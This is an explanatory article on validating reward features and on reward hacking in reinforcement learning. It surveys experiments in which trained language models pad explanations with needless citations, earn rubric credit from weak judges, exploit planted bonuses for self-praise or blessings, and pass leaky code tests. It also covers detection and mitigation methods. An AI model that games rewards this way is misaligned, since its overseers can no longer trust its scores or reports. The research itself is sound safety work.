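| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.066 | Too low | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Sometimes misreads which facts are cited | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 |

Before training, the researchers audited the verifiers on explanations whose citations they controlled, which required no trained model. Some explanations cited a complete reason, some half of one, some every fact, and some only irrelevant facts. The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, and the sufficiency verifier had one of 0.208. The figures in the table come from a second audit, which also covered the judge. The researchers ran it after these training runs but before repeating the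 experiment.

Training followed four patterns:

- **Padding.** With the sufficiency verifier, the model learned to cite more and more facts. One late explanation cited eight when three were enough. On 96 new cases, the verifier reported an average of 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Recall-only scoring had the same effect. The explanations didn't get longer, so a check on length would have missed the problem.
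- **Starvation.** The training method compares eight explanations of the same decision and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The outcome-only verifier soon gave all eight full marks, which left nothing to reinforce in 137 of 150 steps.
- **Dilution.** Noise wasted part of the training signal. The model ended up better than the noisy verifier's scores suggested, but at the two higher noise levels it was worse than when it started.
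- **Little or no harm.** Coarse categories, outdated rules and the language-model judge often gave the wrong value but seldom the wrong order, and training worked about as well as with the exact reward.

The audit predicted these patterns in advance. A sizeable selection error predicted padding when scores were too high and dilution when they were too low, while a small error predicted little harm. Predicting starvation also required a short trial run to measure how often all eight explanations got the same score. The judge's scores were too high early in training, and the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. But the judge ranked explanations well in the audit, and in a single training run the model did no worse with it than with the exact reward.

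Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the damage, the true quality lost compared with exact-reward training:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that had any effect. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that scored too high and 0.77 for those that scored too low. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.204. The researchers fitted the constants to these same runs, so this match is weaker evidence for the formula than it seems. For the starved run, the formula predicted only about half of the damage.

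They then repeated the experiment with different training software, two models and eight configurations. Two of the configurations tested every verifier, and the four patterns reappeared in both. The sufficiency verifier caused damage in all ten runs, though in three the damage was small enough to be due to chance. Again, verifiers that scored too high did more damage for a given amount of selection error.

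The size of the damage did not replicate. It had averaged 0.218 for the sufficiency verifier but was now between 0.017 and 0.096. The researchers found that neither numerical precision, longer training nor the number of trainable parameters explained the difference. In one comparison, a better starting model raised the damage from 0.017 to 0.087, perhaps because a weak model can't exploit a fault effectively. An audit like this can therefore show which features need fixing before training, but not how much harm they would do. All the trained models were also small by current standards.

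Even a feature that ranks every clearance correctly can distort the trade-off with other features in a weighted sum. In an invented example, one path passes 5 centimetres from a plate and takes 4 seconds, while another passes at 20 centimetres and takes 6 seconds. With 1 point per centimetre and −5 points per second, the totals are −15 and −10, so the arm takes the wider path. If the program returns the square root of the distance instead, the order of the distances is unchanged and the selection error is still zero, but the totals become about −17.8 and −25.5, so the arm takes the path closer to the plate.

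### A faulty reward that did little measurable harm

Models that learn to program are often rewarded for passing a set of tests. If there are too few tests, wrong programs pass. These *leaky* tests accept the same wrong program every time, so the error doesn't average out as random noise would. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training. Zhang chose the main outcome and the margin for judging it before the experiment.

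Each programming task had about three original tests and an extra set of about 105. Zhang had an untrained model write 16 programs for each task. A task's leakiness was the share of programs that failed the extra tests among those that passed the original ones. One group of models then trained on the original tests and another on the extra tests, with the same 250 tasks and settings.

The audit predicted well where the reward would go wrong. Its leakiness scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. On tasks the audit had marked as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. With two other model families, the rank correlations were 0.81 and 0.70.

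Yet the models trained on leaky tests were hardly worse at programming. Their training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher than the other group's, but on new tasks, scored with the extra tests, they were 0.20 points behind. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

The leaked reward doesn't seem to have taught the models anything new. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and wrong programs' share of the reward didn't grow during training. The padded explanations may differ because citing every fact raises the score on almost any decision, whereas a wrong program usually passes the tests for only one task, so there is no general trick to learn. Zhang's models were also small and their tasks short. Exploitation showed no sign of growing when training ran twice as long, although the data for one of the two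 families tested were too weak to rule it out.

Zhang also checked the reference measurement with a review of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests in the main experiment. Under the review's rules, which a person had approved, only about 48% of these programs were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of defects in the extra tests, such as invalid inputs. Counting every failure as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

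### Isn't the trained agent's performance all that matters?

If a faulty reward can train a good programmer, a designer might decide to skip the feature tests and judge only the finished agent. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a formula for this view, based on work by Singh, Lewis and Barto in 2009:

R\* ∈ arg max E[F(A(R))]

A designer can judge a reward by training agents on it and scoring how well they do the job. The best reward is the one whose trained agents score highest on average. Eureka chooses between its generated rewards this way. A grasping reward might combine the gripper's closeness to an object, contact with it and the object's height, but the designer cares about how reliably the agent picks things up, and the names of the features don't affect that.

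Training an agent tests the features, the weights and the learning algorithm together, and it can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. It can also show that sound features still produce a bad agent. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners eight ready-made features for landing a simulated spacecraft and asked them only to set the weights. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad an average of 20% of the time when the practitioners worked without the coefficient, and 63% when they could see it as they worked. These figures are rough because the groups had only five and six people, but testing the features individually would not have revealed the bad weights.

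F is also a measurement, so if a reward is judged only by F, then F needs the same checks as a feature. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared a benchmark's scores with the ratings of two of its authors, who watched clips of trained robots and rated how fully the robots had completed their tasks. The correlation between ratings and scores was 0.78 on a set of simple arm tasks, 0.36 on tasks that involve helping a patient, and 0.26 on tasks for a humanoid robot. Some of the disagreement may come from the raters' errors, because contact force and speed are hard to judge from video. But the benchmark clearly had faults too. A humanoid could earn a high score for walking by hopping backwards. A robot that scratched a patient's itch scored well although at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

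A total score can hide a fault that its parts would reveal. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real access policies that were not in any model's training data. The model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest of the six overall scores, 0.779. It cited nearly every fact, so its recall was 0.965, but its precision of 0.702 was almost the lowest. The differences in overall score were small enough to be due to chance, but someone who looked only at that score would have had no reason to suspect padding.

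When an agent does badly, end-to-end evaluation doesn't show why, and the designer might even blame a sound feature. Suppose the arm's clearance feature is correct, but its speed penalty uses the speed the program requested, and the arm moves faster than that in open spaces. Fast movements sometimes throw the ball out of the gripper. The table uses invented numbers to show how many runs end in a breakage.

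| Clearance | Slow runs | Fast runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 6 of 40 (15%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Over 20 cm | 0 of 10 (0%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Across all the runs, clearance seems unrelated to breakages, but among runs at similar speeds, those with more clearance have fewer breakages. The faulty speed feature hides this connection because the arm moves fastest where it has the most room. A low weight on clearance can also hide it. If the arm always cuts corners and passes 2 to 4 centimetres from everything, the clearance scores vary too little to predict much.

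A few tests can narrow down the cause:

1. Guide the arm along a careful path and calculate its reward. If this is higher than the reward for the arm's own path, the reward had the right preference and the training or planning failed. If it is lower, the reward is at fault.
2. Replace the clearance feature with a reference measurement and retrain. If breakages fall sharply, the feature was probably wrong.
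3. If they don't, keep the reference measurement and raise its weight. If breakages fall now, the weight was too low.
4. Otherwise, replace the other features in the same way, one at a time.

Judging only the trained agent also encourages designers to adjust the reward until one particular agent behaves well. Knox and colleagues learned how eight of the driving rewards were designed, and all eight came from trial and error. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) showed by experiment that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, and they saw the same overfitting when they watched experts design rewards. A reward that worked with one algorithm may fail with another, and the designer won't know which of the reward's features are safe to keep.

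Performance is a fair test, though, of features that are there only to help the agent learn. Knox and colleagues advise keeping such hints separate from the true reward and using methods that leave the best policy unchanged. A hint with a misleading name then does little damage if the agent performs well. But if "distance from fragile objects" is in the reward because the designer doesn't want plates broken, it needs evidence beyond the agent's performance, since the trained agent will eventually face a table that nobody tested it on.

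## Does a valid feature stay valid while an agent is trained on it?

A designer tests a feature on the trajectories available before training, but training changes the trajectories. The agent increasingly chooses behaviour that scores highly, whether the score is high because the behaviour is good or because the feature is wrong. The tested trajectories then no longer represent what the agent does.

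An invented example shows how quickly training can make a valid feature invalid. On 99% of an arm's ordinary paths, the program measures the ball's clearance correctly, and the clearances range evenly from 5 to 40 centimetres. On the other 1%, the ball passes 5 centimetres from a plate but hides it from the camera, so the program reports 45 centimetres, the distance to the next fragile object. Across all ordinary paths, the reported and true clearances have a correlation of 0.92, which most designers would accept.

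Now the arm compares n ordinary paths and takes the one with the highest score. If any of them is wrongly scored, the arm takes it, because its score of 45 is higher than every correct score. The chance that the arm takes a wrongly scored path is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Paths compared | Chance that the chosen path is wrongly scored | Average score (cm) | Average true clearance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 22.7 | 22.3 |
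| 10 | 10% | 37.6 | 33.8 |
| 100 | 63% | 43.0 | 17.7 |
| 300 | 95% | 44.7 | 6.7 |

Comparing ten paths makes the arm safer, but comparing 100 makes it less safe than choosing a path at random, even though the average score is still rising. The program doesn't change, and a designer who retested it on ordinary paths would still find it right 99% of the time.

Reinforcement learning has an effect similar to picking from a list by score, because each update makes high-scoring actions more likely. It can also reach behaviour that random sampling would almost never produce, such as circling a lagoon in a boat race.

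### When does a correlated score stop being safe to optimise?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings were too expensive to collect on the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised responses against a smaller model and tracked the gold score.

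They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which is larger the more the probabilities of different responses have moved away from those of the original model. For choosing the best of n responses it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten responses and 3.6 for 100. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

Best of n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

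Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early gain and β the damage that builds up later. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this curve using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. A larger policy's gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, larger networks often did worse on the true reward.

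Ordinary noise would not produce such a fall. If a score is the true value X plus an independent error Z, and both are normally distributed, then a fixed share of any rise in the score is real:

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the true value, that share is 80%. The score exaggerates the improvement, but more optimisation never lowers the true value. The true value can fall only if the errors are of another kind, such as the rare, large ones in the hidden plate example.

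*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises that limit slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by at most log 10 ≈ 2.3, and by this formula the attainable gain grows by only about 12%.

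*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more general account that also covers hand-written rewards. The *base policy* is the ordinary behaviour that the designer has in mind. A *proxy* is a reward that correlates positively with the true reward (r > 0) over the states and actions of the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. For example, mean speed is a proxy for short journeys when people drive normally, but Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation across their own agents' trajectories.

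The definition allows the proxy to be badly wrong wherever the base policy seldom goes. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a limit on the damage:

(true gain) / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ (proxy gain) / σ̃ − √((1 − r²)χ²) ]

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the agent's behavior differs from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the agent often does things that the base policy rarely does.

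In the invented example, r is 0.92. For an arm that compares ten paths, the formula guarantees that the average clearance rises by at least 7.3 centimetres, and it actually rises by 11.5. For 100 paths, the same correlation allows a loss of up to 6.7 centimetres, and the average clearance actually falls by 4.6. A designer therefore can't judge whether a correlation is high enough without considering how far training will move the agent.

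The formula doesn't apply if the agent does something that the base policy never does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward for such behavior, so the true reward could be arbitrarily low.

### What happened when agents trained on rubrics?

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment that tracked a feature's errors through training. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria. A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the met criteria's share of the total weight. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, twice on medical questions and twice on scientific ones, with a weak judge in one run and a strong judge in the other.

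A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reference measurement by applying the same rubrics to the same answers, but it did not influence training. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects.

The researchers checked every 25 training steps which criteria the training judge had begun to credit since the last check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

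E(t) = Σ w N(t) J(t) / Σ w N(t)

The sums run over all criteria and questions, and w is each criterion's weight. N(t) is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and J(t) is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
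|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Random mistakes by the judge could account for some of these percentages, since they would lead it to newly credit some criteria wrongly even if the answers stayed equally good. The rate would also rise if real improvements became rarer. But the weak judge's reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off, which suggests that the model was learning to earn credit it didn't deserve. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points in medicine.

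Training with the weak judge still helped somewhat. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

Some of the strong judge's apparent errors may have been mistakes by the panel. On answers that human experts had also marked, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the individual panel members did. The weak judge matched the experts less well than GPT-OSS-120B or any panel member.

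Across the four runs, the researchers found 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion that the panel unanimously rejected. They sorted these into three types, illustrated here with invented examples:

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion asks for several things and the judge accepts only some of them. An answer has to name a drug's benefit and its main risk, but gets credit for the benefit alone.
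- **Implicit content treated as explicit (34.6%).** The judge fills in something that the answer never states. An answer recommends a blood test without giving the required reason, and the judge infers the reason.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea or the right general topic. The criterion asks for a particular cause of anaemia, and the answer discusses anaemia in general.

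The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. Splitting a criterion with several requirements into separate items is therefore a sensible precaution with any judge, though the experiment didn't test it.

### What if the rubric leaves something out?

With the strong judge, the medical model satisfied more of its rubrics. When the panel compared answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models compared answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

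| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably contributed to this. Criteria that required an answer to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that required it to be correct or to avoid something carried 8.6%. During training, satisfaction of the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and satisfaction of the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easy, but nobody can list every false or irrelevant statement it might include.

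Training with a stronger judge reduced the drop in quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the overall rating given by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The instructions for the comparison without rubrics also asked the judges to rate conciseness and mark down long lists that contained errors, which may have increased the preference for the original model's shorter answers. No people compared the answers, and each setting had only one training run. But the lower ratings for correctness and relevance are hard to attribute to taste.

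The experiment separates a faulty implementation from an incomplete specification. If a judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, the implementation is faulty, and a better judge can fix it. If the rubric barely mentions accuracy, the specification is incomplete, and even a perfect judge will reward inaccurate answers. Likewise, if an arm's written definition mentions only glassware, a better object detector won't make the plate safer.

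Two comparisons can tell these faults apart. Scoring the same behaviour against the same definition with a more trusted method exposes implementation errors. Asking people or strong judges which behaviour they prefer, without showing them the definition, can expose something the definition leaves out.

Several newer methods change the rubric or how it enters the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains on varying subsets of the criteria so that the model can't rely on any single one, but this can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that adds negative rules during training when it detects new exploits. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores for some aspects of quality fell while the total rubric score rose. They look for missing aspects in judgments of overall preference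 and add them to the reward, which generally improved responses in their tests on chat, science and medicine. Without changing the training method, a designer can check for falling scores by plotting each criterion as well as the total.

### How long does a planted bias stay hidden?

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when a model begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed called CHERRL in which both are known. They took a judge's normal score and added 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen trait:

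biased score = normal score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The four traits were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. For each trait, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two sets of tasks, one about health and one about following instructions. They defined the start of exploitation as the step when the bonus had clearly begun to separate the two scores and the trait had become common among high-scoring answers.

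The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, but at very different times. The odds ratio in the table compares how common the trait was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the trait was more common in good answers.

| Tasks | Rewarded trait | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
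| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |

Traits that already correlated with good answers tended to take over sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a trait along with the real improvements, so the model produces it and receives the bonus more often. Six runs are too few to establish this, but a designer would expect it of features that are hard to tell apart from quality.

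A trial run of 100 steps would have revealed only two of the six exploits. The late ones were harmful too. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

Once discovered, an exploit seemed to spread faster if the model could easily produce the trait. When asked directly, the model produced the required words, blessings or self-praise at least 95% of the time, but the required format only 66% of the time. The format also spread more slowly than the other traits once exploitation began. A more capable model might not have difficulty with the format.

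The planted bonuses were larger and simpler than many natural biases probably are, so these step counts don't transfer to other training runs. The normal score also came from a language model with unknown biases.

### Checking the feature again during training

A designer can repeat the validation on fresh trajectories from the current agent:

1. At regular intervals, save a random sample of the agent's new trajectories and a separate sample of its highest-scoring ones.
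2. Score both with a reference measurement that never enters the reward.
3. Compare the size and direction of the errors with those from the previous check.
4. If the errors are growing, inspect the trajectories, repair the feature and test it again before continuing.

The random sample shows how common the errors have become, and the high-scoring sample is a good place to look for new exploits. In the hidden-plate example, the share of wrongly scored paths rises from 1% to 10% while the true clearance is still improving, so repeating the check could catch the problem before it does any harm.

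The reference must contain information that the reward lacks. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for rewards that only accept or reject an answer. Suppose two worlds have the same agent and the same checking program, but every accepted answer is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. The program returns the same verdicts in both, so the agents learn the same things and leave identical training records. However detailed those records are, analyzing them alone cannot distinguish the two worlds.

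In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the program grading its answers checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After training, the program accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were fully correct. The researchers then audited accepted answers in full and used the results to adjust training. The share of fully correct answers rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. They had designed the task to make cheating easy, so auditing a quarter may not be enough for other tasks. Once audits influence training, the designer also needs separate checks to test the result.

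Two methods appear to do what this proof rules out. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads training logs, compares early and late answers and estimates when exploitation began. It was given the tasks, rubrics, answers and biased scores, but not the normal scores. Across six runs, the best version's estimates differed from the reference starting points by an average of 20 steps, while simpler monitors that read one step at a time detected nothing in three of those runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

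The other method, from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is the *self-internalization gap*. The model first writes answers with the rubric in front of it. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are for the same model with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [ log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question, rubric) ]

The logarithms are averaged over tokens, which are words or parts of words. The gap is normally negative, and a value closer to zero means that the model's usual answers have become more like those it writes when it can see the rubric. In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped moving toward zero or reversed midway through training, around when the panel's score peaked, while the training reward showed no such change.

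Neither method contradicts the proof. The log-reading agent applies its own standard for a good answer. The gap relies on the model already being able to follow a rubric, and the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it could see the criteria, about twice the best score training achieved without them. Both methods could fail on an exploit that the language model itself misjudges as a good answer. The gap also can't detect what a rubric omits, because it compares the model's answers with answers written for that same rubric.

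### Stopping early and staying close to familiar behaviour

A designer who sees the feature failing can stop training and keep an earlier version of the agent. In the medical runs with the weak judge, the version with the best self-internalization gap scored at most 0.13% below the best panel score, while versions chosen by the training reward scored 0.45% to 1.81% below it. The difference was small because the panel's score fell only slightly after its peak. Stopping at the right time would matter far more in the hidden-plate example.

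A stopping rule can also end training too early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a rule that stops training before the true reward could begin to fall. It prevented a decline in every case, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

Another option is to penalise the agent for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues did this by subtracting a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. They tested five settings, including a simulation of giving insulin to patients with diabetes, where the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. In all five, the agent did worse than the base policy without a penalty and better than it with the best penalty they tried. In the insulin simulation, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the base policy, −599.0 without a penalty and −47.6 with one, close to the −43.4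 of an agent trained on the true reward.

Those results used the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a designer would need a reference measurement to find that strength. The type of penalty also mattered. Language model training usually penalises changes in the choice made at each step. In the insulin simulation, this didn't improve on the base policy, because slightly smaller doses can, over time, move glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the states that the agent reaches worked better.

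Liu and colleagues go further and train the agent against the worst true reward that the correlation allows, which improved worst-case results in their experiments. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it can show which weights the agent is most vulnerable to. This helps only if the error is in a weight rather than in the feature itself.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

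An agent could also take account of the conditions under which someone wrote its reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that an agent should treat its stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and as good evidence only in the settings the designer had in mind. If θ\* is the designer's intended set of weights and θ̃ the stated set, they assume

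P(θ̃ | θ\*, design setting) ∝ exp(β θ\*ᵀΦ̃)

Φ̃ is the average value of each feature when an agent follows the stated reward in the design setting, and β reflects how well the designer chooses rewards. A designer is therefore likely to state weights that produce good behaviour in that setting.

Suppose the designer tested the arm in a kitchen with wineglasses and no ceramics, and gave the separate feature "closeness to ceramics" a weight of zero. That feature was always zero in the tests, so any weight on it would have produced the same behaviour. An agent that takes the reward literally treats plates as irrelevant, while one that uses inverse reward design treats the weight as uncertain. The second agent can then choose the path with the best worst-case reward across many possible sets of weights, which keeps the ball away from the plate.

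Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the agent met lava, although the designer had planned only for grass, dirt and a target. An agent that took its reward literally often went through the lava, while a cautious agent usually avoided it. They also tried two sensors that had always agreed during design. In the new setting, one sensor's readings for lava resembled those for the target, and the other's resembled those for grass. The cautious agent headed for a target that both sensors identified as one.

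The method worked less well when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the three expected types. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, so the agent couldn't tell that it was something new. Language-defined features can have the same problem, because many return a single number and discard whatever they couldn't interpret. For example, a program might report "no fragile objects" for a table of unfamiliar ceramics, which gives the agent no reason to be careful.

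But an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid good things as well as bad ones, so the researchers suggest that it ask the designer about whatever it is uncertain of. An arm that has never encountered ceramics could then ask whether plates count as fragile, instead of refusing to cross the table.

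## How much testing is enough to accept a feature?

After testing a feature, the designer has to accept it, repair it or drop it. This decision can be hard even when the feature passes every test. Suppose the program for "distance from fragile objects" gives the right answer in all 300 test scenes. A program that fails in one scene out of 200 on average would still have a 22% chance of getting all 300 right.

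### What does a clean run of tests rule out?

If a feature fails each independent test with probability p, it gets through n tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make a clean run a one-in-20 event:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n above about 30, the solution is close to 3/n. Three hundred tests without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, and lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) explained this *rule of three* to surgeons. It looked at published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk of such an outcome ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

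Failures raise the number of tests required. To bound the failure rate at 1%, the designer needs 299 tests if none fail, 473 if one fails and 628 if two fail. These totals must include every test, even those run before a failure. If the designer restarts the count after each failure without changing anything, a program that fails 1% of the time will eventually pass 300 tests in a row, after about 1,900 tests on average. Restarting is right after a repair, but only with new scenes, because the repair may fit the old ones too closely.

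Checking the bound after every test and stopping as soon as it looks good causes a similar problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the probability that the next test reveals a new kind of failure. This bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. The classic estimate of that probability is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 300 tests reveal many missed plates, one missed glass in shadow and one reflection mistaken for a vase, the estimate is 2/300, or about 0.7%. Someone still has to decide whether two failures are of the same kind.

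Correlations are uncertain too. The usual way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert a correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.8 in 50 scenes, the 95% interval for z is 1.10 ± 0.29, which converts back to a range of about 0.67 to 0.88 for r. With 200 scenes, the range for r narrows to about 0.74 to 0.84.

These calculations assume independent tests, but 50 frames from one video count as far fewer than 50 independent scenes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the programs and judges that supply rewards. In one study, a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, eight answers count as about 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent ones. Three hundred clean tests in groups of eight would then count as about 64, and the upper bound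 would be nearly 5% instead of 1%.

### Where should the tests go?

A bound or an interval holds only for the population the designer sampled. Three hundred tests without a failure in a bright kitchen give no bound for a dim kitchen. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of real operating conditions.

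A random sample of real conditions can leave rare situations almost untested. The rule of three also works within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for the side effects of drugs in different age groups. A designer can calculate a separate bound for each situation and give more tests to those where failures are most serious. The table shows two ways to use 600 tests, with invented shares and severities, and assumes that no test finds a failure.

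| Situation | Share of runs | Cost of a failure | Random sample | Planned sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday crockery | 90% | $10 | 540 tests, bound 0.6% | 150 tests, bound 2% |
| Wineglass partly hidden | 9% | $100 | 54 tests, bound 5.4% | 150 tests, bound 2% |
| Antique vase | 1% | $3,600 | 6 tests, bound 39% | 300 tests, bound 1% |

In the planned sample, the number of tests in each situation is proportional to √(share × cost). This minimises the total loss that the bounds allow, which falls from about $14.70 a run to $0.72. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the designer can be at least 85% confident that all three hold. To estimate the overall failure rate from this sample, the designer has to weight each situation's failure rate by its share of real runs.

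The $14.70 mostly reflects how little we know about the vase and is not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later decision calculations, and recommends using the whole range of plausible rates instead. That range depends on what the designer assumed before testing. After six clean tests, two common "neutral" assumptions give expected failure rates of 12.5% and 7.1%, both far below the 39% upper bound.

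### Which statistics describe the judge?

Some statistics that seem to measure a judge mainly describe the answers it scored. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrated this with 210 short answers to science questions. Zhu built the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdict was known for each of the ten checklist items per question. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them.

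One such statistic is KR-20, a classic measure of how consistently the items in a test rank the people who take it:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)/s²)

In the formula for KR-20, K is the number of items, pⱼ is the share of answers that satisfy item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.5223 with the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 with the correct ones, so a value of 0.52 does not show that the judge is unreliable. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

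Correlations depend on the sample in the same way. Suppose a program's measurements of clearance have random errors with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. If the true clearances range evenly from 5 to 40 centimetres, the program's correlation with them is 0.98. If they range evenly from only 20 to 25 centimetres, the correlation is 0.59, although the program is just as accurate.

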